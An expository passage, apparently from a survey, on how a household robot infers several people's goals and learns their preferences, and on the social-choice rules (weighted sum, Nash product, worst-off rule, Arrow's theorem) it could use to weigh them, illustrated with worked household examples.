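A larger limitation is that all the agents receive the same reward. Bayesian Delegation can work out that Ana is chopping the tomato and Ben the lettuce, but it assumes that both want the salad. If Ben wanted soup, the robot would not consider that explanation, and would infer that he was doing whichever part of the salad best fitted his actions. Wang and colleagues also report that an agent cannot tell when it has finished its own part of a shared sub-task. They expect larger groups to need less flexible arrangements, such as hierarchies, norms and conventions.

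### Inferring who follows whom

Leader-follower graphs simplify the problem further. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2019) use them in *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams* to represent a group that a robot is trying to influence. In their poster *Influencing Human-Robot Teams*, they explain that everyone in the graph follows either a fixed goal or another person, and may change leader at any time. Trained neural networks score how likely each person is to be following each possible leader.

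Scoring pairs takes much less computation than scoring whole combinations. With three people and five goals, each person has seven possible leaders (five goals and two people), so the robot computes 21 scores instead of 343. With ten people and the same five goals, it computes 140 instead of about 289 billion. The networks must still learn from examples of group behaviour. Stanford AI Lab reports that training with more players helps the method generalise but requires collecting more data.

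Kwon and colleagues used the graph in three tasks, where a robot changed who followed whom, distracted a team, or led a team to the best goal. They report that the graph scales with team size. In a 2021 version of the work, Li, Kwon and Sadigh give the example of a quadcopter that has gathered more information than a human rescue team and guides the team towards the right island. A robot that can identify the person others are following doesn't have to persuade everyone. It can also use this information to distract people, so the method's effect on them depends heavily on whose aims the robot serves.

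A graph of this kind doesn't show why people follow others. Chen may follow Ben into the kitchen to help him cook or to ask him to be quiet, and the graph is the same in both cases. Separate scores can also contradict one another by making Ana most likely to follow Ben and Ben most likely to follow Ana, so the designer needs a way to remove such cycles.

Real groups may not divide into leaders and followers either. *Understanding Entrainment in Human Groups* (2024) studied how people working together in twos and threes fall into a common rhythm. Members of the groups of three were less explicit about having a leader than members of pairs. One participant described matching the collective tempo of the two others. Another denied that there was any leader but said that she followed a partner who had gone first. Weighted scores could represent the first case by splitting the weight between the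 two people being followed, but a robot that kept only the strongest link would miss one of them.

More recent work has often returned to pairs. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) defines a follower as someone who chooses the action with the best worst-case result, which amounts to yielding. A leader plans on the assumption that the other will yield. Both players can be leaders, as when two people each expect to go through a doorway first. The extended model allows their roles to change. With three people, one role each would not be enough, because Ana might yield to Chen and still expect Ben to yield to her.

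*LeadVLA* (2026) trains a robot to lead one designated person along a route while adapting to how that person moves. The trained policy had the highest task success of any robot policy in the paper's own benchmark, but it still performed substantially worse than humans. Its performance fell when it had to handle strong interference on the route, interactions with several people, and ambiguity about whom or what an instruction referred to all at once, as it often would in a busy household.

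### Acting to make goals easier to see

A robot that only watches has to wait for people to do something informative. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have the robot steer a person towards situations in which different goals call for different actions. They call these critical decision points. To find them, the robot adds up how much the predicted actions differ:

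informativeness of a state = sum, over all pairs of goals, of the difference between the action probabilities under the two goals

In the earlier hallway example, a person wanted either the vacuum cleaner on the left or the stove on the right. While the hallway runs straight, the person would step forward under either goal, so the informativeness is zero. At the fork, the probability of a step to the left is 0.88 if they want the vacuum cleaner and 0.12 if they want the stove, a difference of 0.76. To learn the person's goal, the robot should therefore help them reach the fork.

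Ghose and colleagues tried this in a cooking task with 30 recipes, in which a person and a robot take turns and only the person knows the dish. The robot looks four moves ahead, exploring the five most likely actions at each move. It favours actions that would be useful for many dishes and should also change its beliefs about the dish substantially. For example, salad and stew share many ingredients. If the robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients, it helps with either dish, and the person must soon put the kale in the bowl or the pan, which reveals the dish.

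In simulation, a recipe took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The method added 0.70 steps, compared with 7.02 for a robot that tried to maximize information gain, 9.46 for a version of the method that ignored earlier actions, and 11.0 for an adapted version of Bayesian Delegation. The robot usually made its first correct guess within the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle.

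The comparison with Bayesian Delegation is not quite fair. That method was designed to divide up a known recipe among cooks who act at the same time, while here the recipe was unknown and the cooks took turns. The adapted version could not share sub-tasks, which was one of the original's main strengths, and it looked only two moves ahead. The simulated person also suited the new method. It carried out valid sequences for one of the 30 recipes, without mistakes, changes of plan or pauses, and the robot's goal predictor had trained on 10,000 valid sequences for each recipe.

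The tests with physical robots involved one human partner at a time, always one of the researchers. Each method was tested in two cooking sessions. In one, the new method needed 1 extra step and the others needed 7 to 10. In the other, it needed 3 and the others needed 8 to 10. In a game of hide-and-seek, a researcher steered the hiding robot along one of six set routes, with five trials for each. With the new method, the seeker caught it after 27 steps on average, and two simpler strategies took 39 and 24 steps longer. These results show that the method runs on real robots, but they are weak evidence about how Ana would behave, because the researcher knew the method and followed a set plan.

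Planning would become much harder with more people. If the robot explores five actions at each move, two rounds of turns with one person take four moves and give 625 possible futures. Two rounds with three people take eight moves and give 390,625. Finding decision points becomes harder too. Thirty goals form 435 pairs, but if three people can each have any of 30 goals, there are 27,000 combinations and about 364 million pairs to compare in every state. The robot could look for decision points separately for each person, but it would then miss how they react to each other.

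Another person can also make a decision point much less informative. Suppose Ben has put his box down in the left branch of the hallway, which lowers the value of a step to the left by 4 whatever Ana wants. She now steps left with a probability of 0.12 if she wants the vacuum cleaner and almost never if she wants the stove. The fork's informativeness falls from 0.76 to 0.12, and the robot learns very little when she turns right. To learn her goal there, it would first have to get Ben to move the box.

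People may also stop responding as the robot expects. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods influenced people in the first few encounters, but that people then adapted and avoided or ignored the robot. The paper's method models this adaptation and maintained its influence better than they did over more than 25 encounters, in studies of 11 people interacting with a drone and 20 people using a driving simulator. The paper formulates the method for one person and states that it can be extended to several.

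Different people also respond to the same action in different ways. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) describes a robot that passes blocks to a person building a tower. Some people put the nearest block at the bottom and others at the top, so the robot has to learn how its current partner reacts before it can influence them. The robot works with one partner at a time. If Ana and Ben built a tower together, the same block could prompt opposite moves from them, and each might wait to see what the other did. An action that reveals Ana's goal may also delay Ben, and the cooking robot's cost function doesn't count that delay.

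## Learning lasting preferences from several teachers

One teacher shows a robot how to get past a box by steering it a metre to the left, and another steers it a metre to the right. If the robot averages the two paths, it drives into the box. Learning a reward function instead of a path does not necessarily help. If the robot assumes that there is one best sideways position, and that people like a path less the further it is from there, the position that best fits both teachers is the middle, where the box is.

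*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the household example of a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so adding the banana may make other fruit fall. The top shelf has some space but is for cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of space but is for toys. People may reasonably disagree about where the banana should go, and a robot that fits one reward function to all their answers is likely to fail.

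A robot with several teachers can pool their data and fit one reward function, fit a separate reward function for each person, or fit a mixture, which assumes a few types of preference with one reward function each. The data can be demonstrations or comparisons, in which a person says which of two robot movements they prefer. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, argues that comparisons are more reliable, because robots are often hard to steer and people rarely demonstrate exactly what they want. However, each comparison provides only a little information.

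### When pooling works

If three teachers all pass the box on the left, at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, the average path is fine. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, studied when pooling works in general. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the box, and that each teacher's weights are a noisy copy of one shared set:

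w_i = w* + η_i

Here w* is the shared set of weights, w_i is the set that teacher i uses, and η_i (eta) is random noise, drawn independently for each teacher from the same distribution. Each teacher acts perfectly according to their own weights. The robot sees one demonstration from each teacher and should do well according to w*, which none of them follows exactly.

The robot can use a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that finds a policy with the same average features as the demonstrations. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with enough teachers and long enough demonstrations, this policy earns about as much reward under w* as picking a teacher at random and copying them throughout. If the noise is small, that reward is close to the best possible.

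Matching average features is safer than averaging paths. In the opening example, both teachers keep a metre away from the box. If distance from the box is one of the features, a robot that goes left half the time and right half the time matches their average, but one that drives straight at the box doesn't. If the designer leaves this feature out, driving straight at the box also matches the average, and the guarantee no longer applies because the teachers care about something the model can't represent.

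The theorem asks for very little from each teacher but a great many teachers. The sufficient number is

n ≥ 72 × d × ln(2/δ) / (ε² × (1 − γ)²)

where d is the number of features, ε (epsilon) is the allowed error in total reward, δ (delta) is the allowed probability of a larger error, and γ (gamma) is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With three features and γ = 0.9, total reward can range from about −17 to 17. To keep the error within 1 with 95% probability, the formula requires about 80,000 teachers, each demonstrating 38 steps. The formula is cautious and far fewer may be enough in practice, but it guarantees nothing for a household of three.

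Adding more teachers also doesn't close the gap between a random teacher and the best policy. In the worst case, that gap grows in proportion to the number of features. In some cases no algorithm can do better than the random teacher, even with unlimited data. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with three actions, each the favourite of exactly a third of the teachers. One action is best under the shared weights, but a different set of shared weights would produce the same split and make another action best.

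They could do better in a simpler setting, where teachers make a single choice and the noise follows a normal distribution. In simulations with 500 teachers, the best option was balanced on two features, while each of the other two options was strong on one feature and weak on the other. Noise pushed most teachers towards one of the lopsided options. The algorithm still identified the balanced option almost every time across a wide range of settings, including some where very few teachers chose it.

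All of this assumes that the teachers disagree by accident. Noothigattu and colleagues defend that assumption for moral questions with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared moral rules to grammar because people share both but make mistakes in applying them. The assumption is plausible for some household tasks, such as carrying a full glass without spilling it. It is much less plausible for the free hour, because Chen is asleep and gets nothing from vacuuming, so the gap between Chen's zero and Ana's 10 reflects a real difference rather than noise.

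### The voting rule inside a pooled model

A robot that pools several people's comparisons usually gives every option a score and adjusts the scores until they best predict the answers under the noisily rational formula. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the people want different things, this method ranks the options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average probability of being chosen over another option in a randomly selected answer. The proof assumes unlimited answers, with every pair of options compared equally often, and a model that can give each option any score.

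In the household example, suppose Ana, Ben and Chen answer equally often and without mistakes, and a tie counts as half. Two of the three prefer vacuuming to cooking, and two prefer it to folding laundry. Ana and Ben prefer it to doing nothing, while Chen is indifferent, which counts as 2.5 out of 3. Vacuuming's Borda count is therefore (0.67 + 0.67 + 0.83) / 3 = 0.72. The last column of the table shows the result when the robot also asks about watering the plants, which is worth 2 to each person.

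| Plan for the hour | Average utility | Borda count | Borda count with plants included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | 6.3 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Cooking | 6.0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Folding laundry | 5.0 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Watering the plants | 2.0 | not included | 0.33 |
| Doing nothing | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

With the original four plans, the pooled model agrees with the average utilities and the robot vacuums. When watering the plants is added as an option, the robot cooks instead, even though nobody wants it to spend the hour on the plants and everyone's other preferences are unchanged. Cooking gains because all three people prefer it to watering, while Chen prefers watering to vacuuming. A majority still prefers vacuuming to cooking, and vacuuming still has the higher average utility. Whoever writes the list of questions can therefore change what the robot does without noticing.

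The pooled model also does not capture how strongly people feel. If cooking were worth 14 to Chen instead of 8, its average utility would rise to 8.0, well above vacuuming. But Chen would give the same answer to every question, so with the original four plans the robot would still vacuum. Recording who gave each answer would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are. They add that ignoring strong preferences is not always bad, since catering to the most extreme ones can be dangerous.

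Pooling is harmless in this respect when disagreement is the same kind of random noise for every option. Under mild conditions, the Borda count then ranks the options by average utility. This resembles the case of like-minded teachers, except that the noise is in each option's value instead of the feature weights.

People also don't answer equally often. If Ana gives 60 answers, Ben 30 and Chen 10, Ana has six times as much influence as Chen on a pooled model, even though Chen may just have been asleep when the robot asked. If the robot records who answered, the designer can correct this by giving each person's answers the same total weight. The corrected model still uses the Borda count, which gives people an incentive to misstate their preferences, so a designer who wants a different rule has to choose one.

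A pooled model can at least show where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced each option's single score with a range of possible scores, which becomes wide when the answers conflict. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, some judged for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, without labeling which was which. The visible content of the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the two combined. A household robot could use a wide range as a reason to ask before acting, though the range alone would not show whether people want different things or are just unsure.

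### Fitting a mixture of types

Myers and colleagues use a mixture of a fixed number of reward functions, each accounting for an unknown share of the answers. The robot estimates the reward functions and their shares together, without knowing which reward function produced which answer. Each answer is a person's ranking of several movements. Myers and colleagues assume that people pick a favourite according to the noisily rational formula, then pick again in the same way from what is left, and so on.

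They use rankings because anonymous comparisons of two options may not be enough to separate the types. Suppose half the answers come from people who rank the shelves top, middle, bottom, and half from people who rank them in reverse. Every pair of shelves then splits the answers evenly, just as it would if half the people ranked them middle, top, bottom and the other half ranked them in reverse. Full rankings distinguish the two populations, because the middle shelf always comes second in the first and never in the second. A ranking helps because it links several comparisons that the robot knows came from the same person at the same time.

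Myers and colleagues rely on a theorem that guarantees the types can be told apart if there are at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! of them, where K is the number of items in each ranking. The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers from 1 up to the result. Rankings of six items are enough for two types, and rankings of eight are enough for up to six, though ranking eight robot movements is a lot to ask of someone who only wants help with a household chore.

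In simulations with 100 pairs of teachers, the robot received 15 rankings of six movements. The two-type model's error fell as rankings came in, while the error of a single reward function stayed roughly constant for the typical pair and became very large for some pairs with opposite preferences. The robot can also choose the question whose answer is expected to be most informative. In a simulated moon-landing game, this took about 35% less data than asking random questions to reach the same accuracy.

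Myers and colleagues then tested the choice of questions with people. For every question in the moon-landing study, they randomly assigned each of the 24 participants to favour either a soft landing or staying in the air. In the banana study, 26 people in 13 pairs ranked videos of a real robot arm according to their own preferences. Each pair gave 15 rankings for each way of choosing questions, on average nine from one person and six from the other. Informative questions reduced the data needed by about 35% in the moon-landing study but only about 10% by the end of the banana task, where both methods learned quickly.

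The banana study is closer to conditions in a home, because the differences came from the participants themselves. But the model was given the number of types, two, which a robot in a new home would not have. Myers and colleagues suggest fitting the model with different numbers of types and comparing the results. They also point out that a type isn't the same as a person, since a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry. A robot that treats the hurry as a lasting preference will keep rushing that driver on days when there is no hurry.

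### Lack of skill or different values

Suppose the people in a household answer questions about how a robot should carry plates, and 70% of their answers are for one at a time and 30% are for a stack. Everyone might want single plates but answer wrongly 30% of the time. Or 70% of the people might want single plates and the rest a stack, with nobody making mistakes. The pooled answers look the same in both cases, but always carrying single plates is right only in the first case. In the second, it would ignore what 30% of the household wants.

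The robot can tell these cases apart by asking the same person the same question again. If everyone shares one preference and makes independent mistakes 30% of the time, a person's two answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If people instead have different preferences and answer reliably, each person's two answers always agree. Most real households will be somewhere in between. The robot needs to know who gave each answer, so this doesn't work with anonymous data.

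Asking someone twice doesn't reveal a mistake they make every time. Ben might always steer the robot arm in a wide arc because he can't control it well, which looks like a preference for wide arcs. The robot can check by performing both the wide arc and a shorter path itself and asking which he prefers, so that his answer doesn't depend on how well he steers. But if he picks the wide arc because he wrongly believes the shorter path would scratch the table, the robot has to show him what happens or ask for his reason.

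Known expertise also helps, but only when a question has a right answer. Suppose Rosa's carer Tom and her daughter disagree about which of two ways of handing over the walking frame is less likely to make Rosa stumble, and similar questions with known answers have shown that Tom is right 95% of the time and the daughter 60%. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that Tom is right is 0.95 × 0.4 / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6), or 93%. If they disagree about whether Rosa should walk before or after lunch, the robot should ask Rosa, because the same calculation would treat her preference as a fact that Tom is better at guessing.

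Siththaranjan and colleagues treat mistakes and differing values as the same mathematical problem, because both affect the answers and are missing from the model's data. This helps predict what a pooled model will learn, but it doesn't help decide what to do next, since a robot should correct for mistakes but has no reason to correct for Chen's wish to sleep.

### Learning from larger groups

Two methods from 2026 show more directly how disagreement affects learning. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons from 100 crowd workers. It learns four reward models and blends them in proportions that depend on the movement being judged. On six walking and running tasks, robots trained this way scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for a single model of the same design. When the same number of comparisons came from only 10 workers, the difference almost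 disappeared. The single model did worse with 100 workers than with 10.

This is good evidence that disagreement makes a pooled model harder to train, but weaker evidence that the blended model serves people with different wishes. The blend depends on the movement, not the person, so Ana and Chen would get the same score for the same movement. With enough data, it should therefore end up with the same Borda ranking as any other pooled model. The test scores also measure how well the robots performed a standard task, not how satisfied each worker was. On a door-opening task, where Yuan and colleagues think the workers largely shared one criterion, the single model succeeded more often (80.8% compared with 74.7%).

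Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, sort people into groups. Their method first learns to describe movements from everyone's recordings, without preference labels. It then starts with a few reward models, assigns each person to the model that best predicts their labels, retrains each model mainly on its own group, and repeats the last two steps. Each person's data also counts toward the other groups' models at 5% of full weight, so that a small group's model doesn't overfit to its members.

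Kim and colleagues tested this on 30 simulated users, who each gave 50 or 100 good-or-bad labels, depending on the robot. When the labels had no errors, dividing the users into three or five groups with one model each gave higher utility than one pooled model or 30 separate ones, both on average and for the worst-off 30% of users. These advantages largely remained when 16% or 28% of the labels were wrong. The separate models did poorly because 50 or 100 labels were too few to learn a reward function from scratch. Kim and colleagues expect individual models to do better when data are plentiful. But people have to supply those data, and *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes that research on learning individual preferences has mostly measured final accuracy and paid less attention to the experience of teaching.

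Some methods learn one model that takes a description of the user as an input. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) infers this description from the user's own comparisons, without user-type labels. Kim and colleagues found that, with so few labels, two such methods also did worse than grouping. But they had to adapt both from language models, so the comparison may favour their own method.

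Grouping still left some users badly served. On one four-legged robot, average utility was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the worst-off 30% averaged 0.17. All the users were programs that gave different weights to the same three features, such as stability and speed, and real people may care about things no designer listed. Kim and colleagues also had in mind devices such as exoskeletons, where each wearer can have their own group's policy. Ana, Ben and Chen share one robot. Knowing each person's group would improve its estimate of what they want, but the robot still could not follow three policies in the same hour.

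A household has too few people to form its own groups, but a manufacturer could learn them from other homes. The robot would then only have to find out which group each person resembles. Suppose one group's model typically gives each of a person's labels a probability of 0.7, a second group's model gives each 0.6, and both groups seemed equally likely at first. After five labels, the first group is only about twice as likely as the second, but after 50 it is more than 2,000 times as likely. But if nobody in the other homes works nights, the robot may confidently put Chen in a group that likes vacuuming in the morning.

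## Choosing a rule for weighing people against each other

Even a robot that knew exactly what everyone in the household wanted would need a rule for combining their utilities. The table repeats the utilities for the free hour and adds three ways of combining them.

| Plan for the hour | Ana | Ben | Chen | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
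| Cooking | 7 | 3 | 8 | 18 | 168 | 3 |
| Folding laundry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the sum vacuums, one that maximises the product cooks, and one that considers only the person who does worst folds laundry. If the three people vote for their favourite chore, vacuuming wins two to one. If Chen's wishes have strict priority, the robot cooks.

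The three numerical rules are closely related. *Optimal Voting* (2026) treats them as settings of one formula, the power mean:

W = ((u₁^p + u₂^p + … + u_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here u_i is the utility of person i and n is the number of people. With p = 1 the formula gives the average, which ranks plans in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0 it ranks them like the product, and as p falls towards minus infinity only the lowest utility matters. Lower values of p give more weight to people who do badly. In the household, the robot vacuums if p is above about 0.86, cooks if p is between about −1 and about 0.86, and folds laundry if p is below about −1. A designer who starts from the sum therefore has to give only slightly more weight to people who do badly for the robot to switch from vacuuming to cooking.

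### The weighted sum

The weighted sum gives each person a weight w_i and maximises

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_n u_n

The best support for ranking options by a weighted sum of people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves sets out the premises in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each person ranks risky options by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The overall ranking, which the robot is supposed to follow, has the same form. Finally, if an option is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the overall ranking orders options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

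Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics. Suppose the robot could mend Ana's coat and clean Ben's bicycle. In a both-or-neither gamble, a coin toss decides whether it does both jobs or none. In a one-or-the-other gamble, the toss decides which job it does. Ana has a 50% chance of a mended coat either way, and Ben has a 50% chance of a clean bicycle, so the gambles are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. If V is the overall value of an outcome, then

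½ V(both) + ½ V(neither) = ½ V(coat only) + ½ V(bicycle only)

Setting V(neither) to zero gives V(both) = V(coat only) + V(bicycle only). Mending the coat affects only Ana, so the overall ranking has to agree with hers there, and V(coat only) must be her utility times some constant. Likewise, V(bicycle only) must be Ben's utility times some constant, and these two constants are the weights.

People who value equality for its own sake can reject the step that makes the two gambles equally good, because Ana and Ben always end up equal in the both-or-neither gamble but never in the one-or-the-other gamble. Greaves acknowledges that such people have a principled reason to reject the premise behind this step. A defender of the sum can reply that a robot that insisted on the both-or-neither gamble would be doing so for neither person's sake, since neither Ana nor Ben has any reason of their own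 to prefer it.

Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, and the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that such numbers need not measure well-being. If Chen prefers a guaranteed plain meal to a gamble on a very good one, the very good meal may add little more to Chen's well-being than the plain one, or Chen may just dislike gambling. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale until decision theory provided one, so the disagreement is mostly about words. Even if she is right, a robot using these utilities will treat Chen's caution as part of how much things matter to Chen.

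Harsanyi's theorem does not determine what the weights should be, a criticism Greaves accepts as fair. Because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk can absorb any weights into the utilities by changing the units. In the household, if Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1, raising Chen's weight from 1 to anything above 1.125 makes the robot cook instead of vacuum. The theorem therefore doesn't justify counting everyone equally, although people often cite it for that.

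*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies the theorem to a robot with several principals. If the principals have the same beliefs about what will happen, and the robot may choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. No set of weights makes folding laundry the best plan. A robot that vacuums with a probability of 35% and otherwise cooks gives Ana 8.05, Ben 5.1 and Chen 5.2 on average, which is better for all three than the 5 they each get from laundry. Folding laundry is therefore Pareto-optimal only if the robot cannot choose at random.

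### The worst-off rule

The worst-off rule maximises the lowest utility:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, u_n)

The philosopher John Rawls argued for a rule of this kind by imagining people who choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi used the same thought experiment to defend the sum, because he assumed that people would consider themselves equally likely to be anyone. Someone with an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Chen expects 6.3 from vacuuming and 5 from laundry. They would prefer laundry only if they were very averse to the risk of being Chen.

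The rule is easier to defend as a guarantee. Family members can't easily move out because they dislike the robot's decisions, and if their preferences stay the same, a robot that maximises the sum will leave Chen with nothing in every such hour. Under the worst-off rule, nobody gets less than 5. (It is a further question whether the guarantee should cover each hour or a longer period.)

Protecting the worst-off person is different from making people equal. Common measures of inequality can favour an outcome that is worse for everyone, as Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Welfarist Control Design*, a tutorial for engineers who design automated systems that share scarce resources. In the household, people are equal whether the robot works or does nothing, so a robot that only minimised inequality would have no reason to fold the laundry.

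However, the worst-off rule rejects any gain to other people, however large, if it costs the worst-off person anything. If vacuuming were worth 1,000 each to Ana and Ben and 4.9 to Chen, the robot would still fold laundry. Hall and colleagues describe a compromise, which in terms of utilities is

W = (1 − γ) × average utility + γ × lowest utility

where γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. The robot vacuums if γ is below 0.1, cooks if it is between 0.1 and 0.33, and folds laundry if it is higher. With any γ below 1, a large enough gain to Ana and Ben can outweigh a small loss to Chen. The designer still has to choose γ, and this household shows that fairly small differences in γ matter.

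### The Nash product

The Nash product multiplies people's gains over a benchmark:

W = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (u_n − d_n)

Here d_i is what person i gets without any agreement. In the household, no agreement means the robot does nothing, which is worth 0 to everyone.

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should expect from a bargain. He required that no other available bargain be better for both, and that people in symmetrical positions gain equally. He also required that ruling out bargains they would not have chosen anyway not change the outcome, and that the outcome not depend on the units of either person's utility, because those are arbitrary. Nash proved that only the bargain with the highest product of the two people's gains meets all four conditions.

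To see why, we can choose units in which both people gain exactly 1 at the bargain with the highest product. No available bargain can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and the (1, 1) bargain would have a higher product. We can then add bargains until the set is symmetrical, still without any total above 2. In this larger set, (1, 1) is the solution because it is the only bargain that treats the two people equally and cannot be improved for both. Removing the added bargains does not change the solution, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

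One of Nash's examples shows how the product favours the person who gains less. Bill and Jack swap belongings, and in the solution Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Bill kept a ball that he values at 2 and Jack values at 1, Bill would gain 14 and Jack 4. That would raise the sum from 17 to 18 but lower the product from 60 to 56. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) says that in larger groups the product similarly favours outcomes with broad approval over ones that please some people at the expense of others. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) argues that the product combines fairness and efficiency instead of trading one for the other. That seems too strong for the household, where the product gives Ben 3 out of a possible 9.

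Maximizing the product also gives each person a kind of veto. Vacuuming leaves Chen with nothing, so its product is zero no matter how much the others gain. If Ana had a dust allergy and vacuuming were worth 1,000 to her, the robot would still cook. Nash's own model weakens this veto by allowing lotteries. With the original utilities, the highest product comes from vacuuming with a probability of about 35% and otherwise cooking. With Ana's allergy, the probability of vacuuming rises to about 60%, but few households would want a robot to settle such a matter by chance.

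The benchmark is a more serious problem. Suppose Ben could get 3 without any agreement, perhaps by ordering a takeaway. Cooking then gives him no gain. The products become 0 for vacuuming, 0 for cooking and 50 for laundry, so the robot folds laundry. People with good alternatives therefore do better under this rule. That makes sense as a prediction of how people bargain, but it seems a poor reason to give less to Rosa, who can't reach the garden without help and has the worst alternative in her home. Hall and colleagues allow the designer to choose a different benchmark, such as a minimum level of service, but this helps Rosa only if the designer sets hers high enough.

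In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that another reasonable set of four conditions leads to a different unique solution for two people. Their solution compares how much each person gains as a share of the most that person could gain. If the robot extends this to the three chores by maximising the smallest share, vacuuming scores 0, cooking 0.33 and laundry 0.5, so the robot folds laundry.

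### Voting and Arrow's theorem

Voting needs only rankings, which are much easier to collect than utilities. People are also used to it, and losing a vote may be easier to accept than losing to a formula. But votes, like pooled comparisons, don't reflect how strongly people feel.

Counting only first choices also ignores most of each ranking. The robot could instead compare the chores in pairs and see which one the majority prefers in each pair. Vacuuming beats both cooking and laundry this way, so the answer stays the same. But suppose folding laundry were worth 10 to Ben instead of 5. Different majorities would then prefer vacuuming to cooking, cooking to laundry, and laundry to vacuuming. Whichever chore the robot chose, two of the three people would rather it did another.

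Arrow's theorem shows that better voting rules cannot remove every such problem. It concerns rules that take any possible combination of individual rankings of three or more options and produce one consistent group ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
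- No one person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

Majority voting between pairs of options doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. The Borda count, the rule behind pooled preference models, violates independence, meaning that its ranking of two options can depend on a third. This is why adding the option of watering the plants made the robot cook instead of vacuum.

The theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings, so it does not apply to a rule that uses utilities that can be compared between people. In the example where Ben loves laundry, the utilities sum to 19 for vacuuming, 18 for cooking and 20 for laundry, so the robot folds laundry and there is no cycle. The equally weighted sum meets all three of Arrow's conditions, because it compares two plans using only people's utilities for those two plans and gives no one the final say.

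Hall and colleagues explain that, even with numerical utilities, the impossibility remains if each person's utilities are on a separate scale with no known relation to anyone else's. Sen showed that allowing some comparisons between people avoids it. The robot can maximise a weighted sum if it can compare gains and losses, for example by judging that Ana gains more from the vacuuming than Chen gains from the cooking. To apply the worst-off rule, it has to compare utility levels, for example by judging that Chen is worse off than Ben. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, draws the same distinction and notes that most everyday comparisons are about gains. The Nash product requires no comparison between people, but it relaxes the independence condition because the ranking of two plans also depends on the benchmark.

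A robot that has collected only a few votes can't switch to the product rule or the worst-off rule later. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes two groups that give identical answers when each person compares two options once. Everyone in one group is indifferent, while the other group is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Using either rule requires telling these groups apart, so the robot has to ask each person for more than a single choice.

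### Strict priority

Arrow's other conditions can hold if one person decides. Under strict priority for Chen, the robot does what Chen likes best and considers Ana and Ben only to break ties. It doesn't have to compare utilities between people, and the clear order of priority makes its actions easy to explain.

Giving one person this power is easiest to defend when the others have agreed to it. Ana and Ben might decide that whoever worked the night shift chooses what happens the next morning. In a hospital, a patient may accept that a nurse decides when the robot brings medication. Hall and colleagues consider equal treatment natural when people have equal standing, but say it may be inappropriate when people have priority levels that were set in advance.

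Under this rule, the most trivial wish of the person in charge outweighs everything else. If cooking were worth 0.1 to Chen and the other chores nothing, the robot would still cook, and Ana and Ben would lose 9 between them. The best reply to this objection is that people rarely consent to unlimited authority. Ana and Ben may have meant that Chen decides about noise, in which case Chen can rule out vacuuming but has no special say in whether the robot cooks or does laundry. If the robot applies the rule beyond the scope they agreed to, their consent no longer justifies it.

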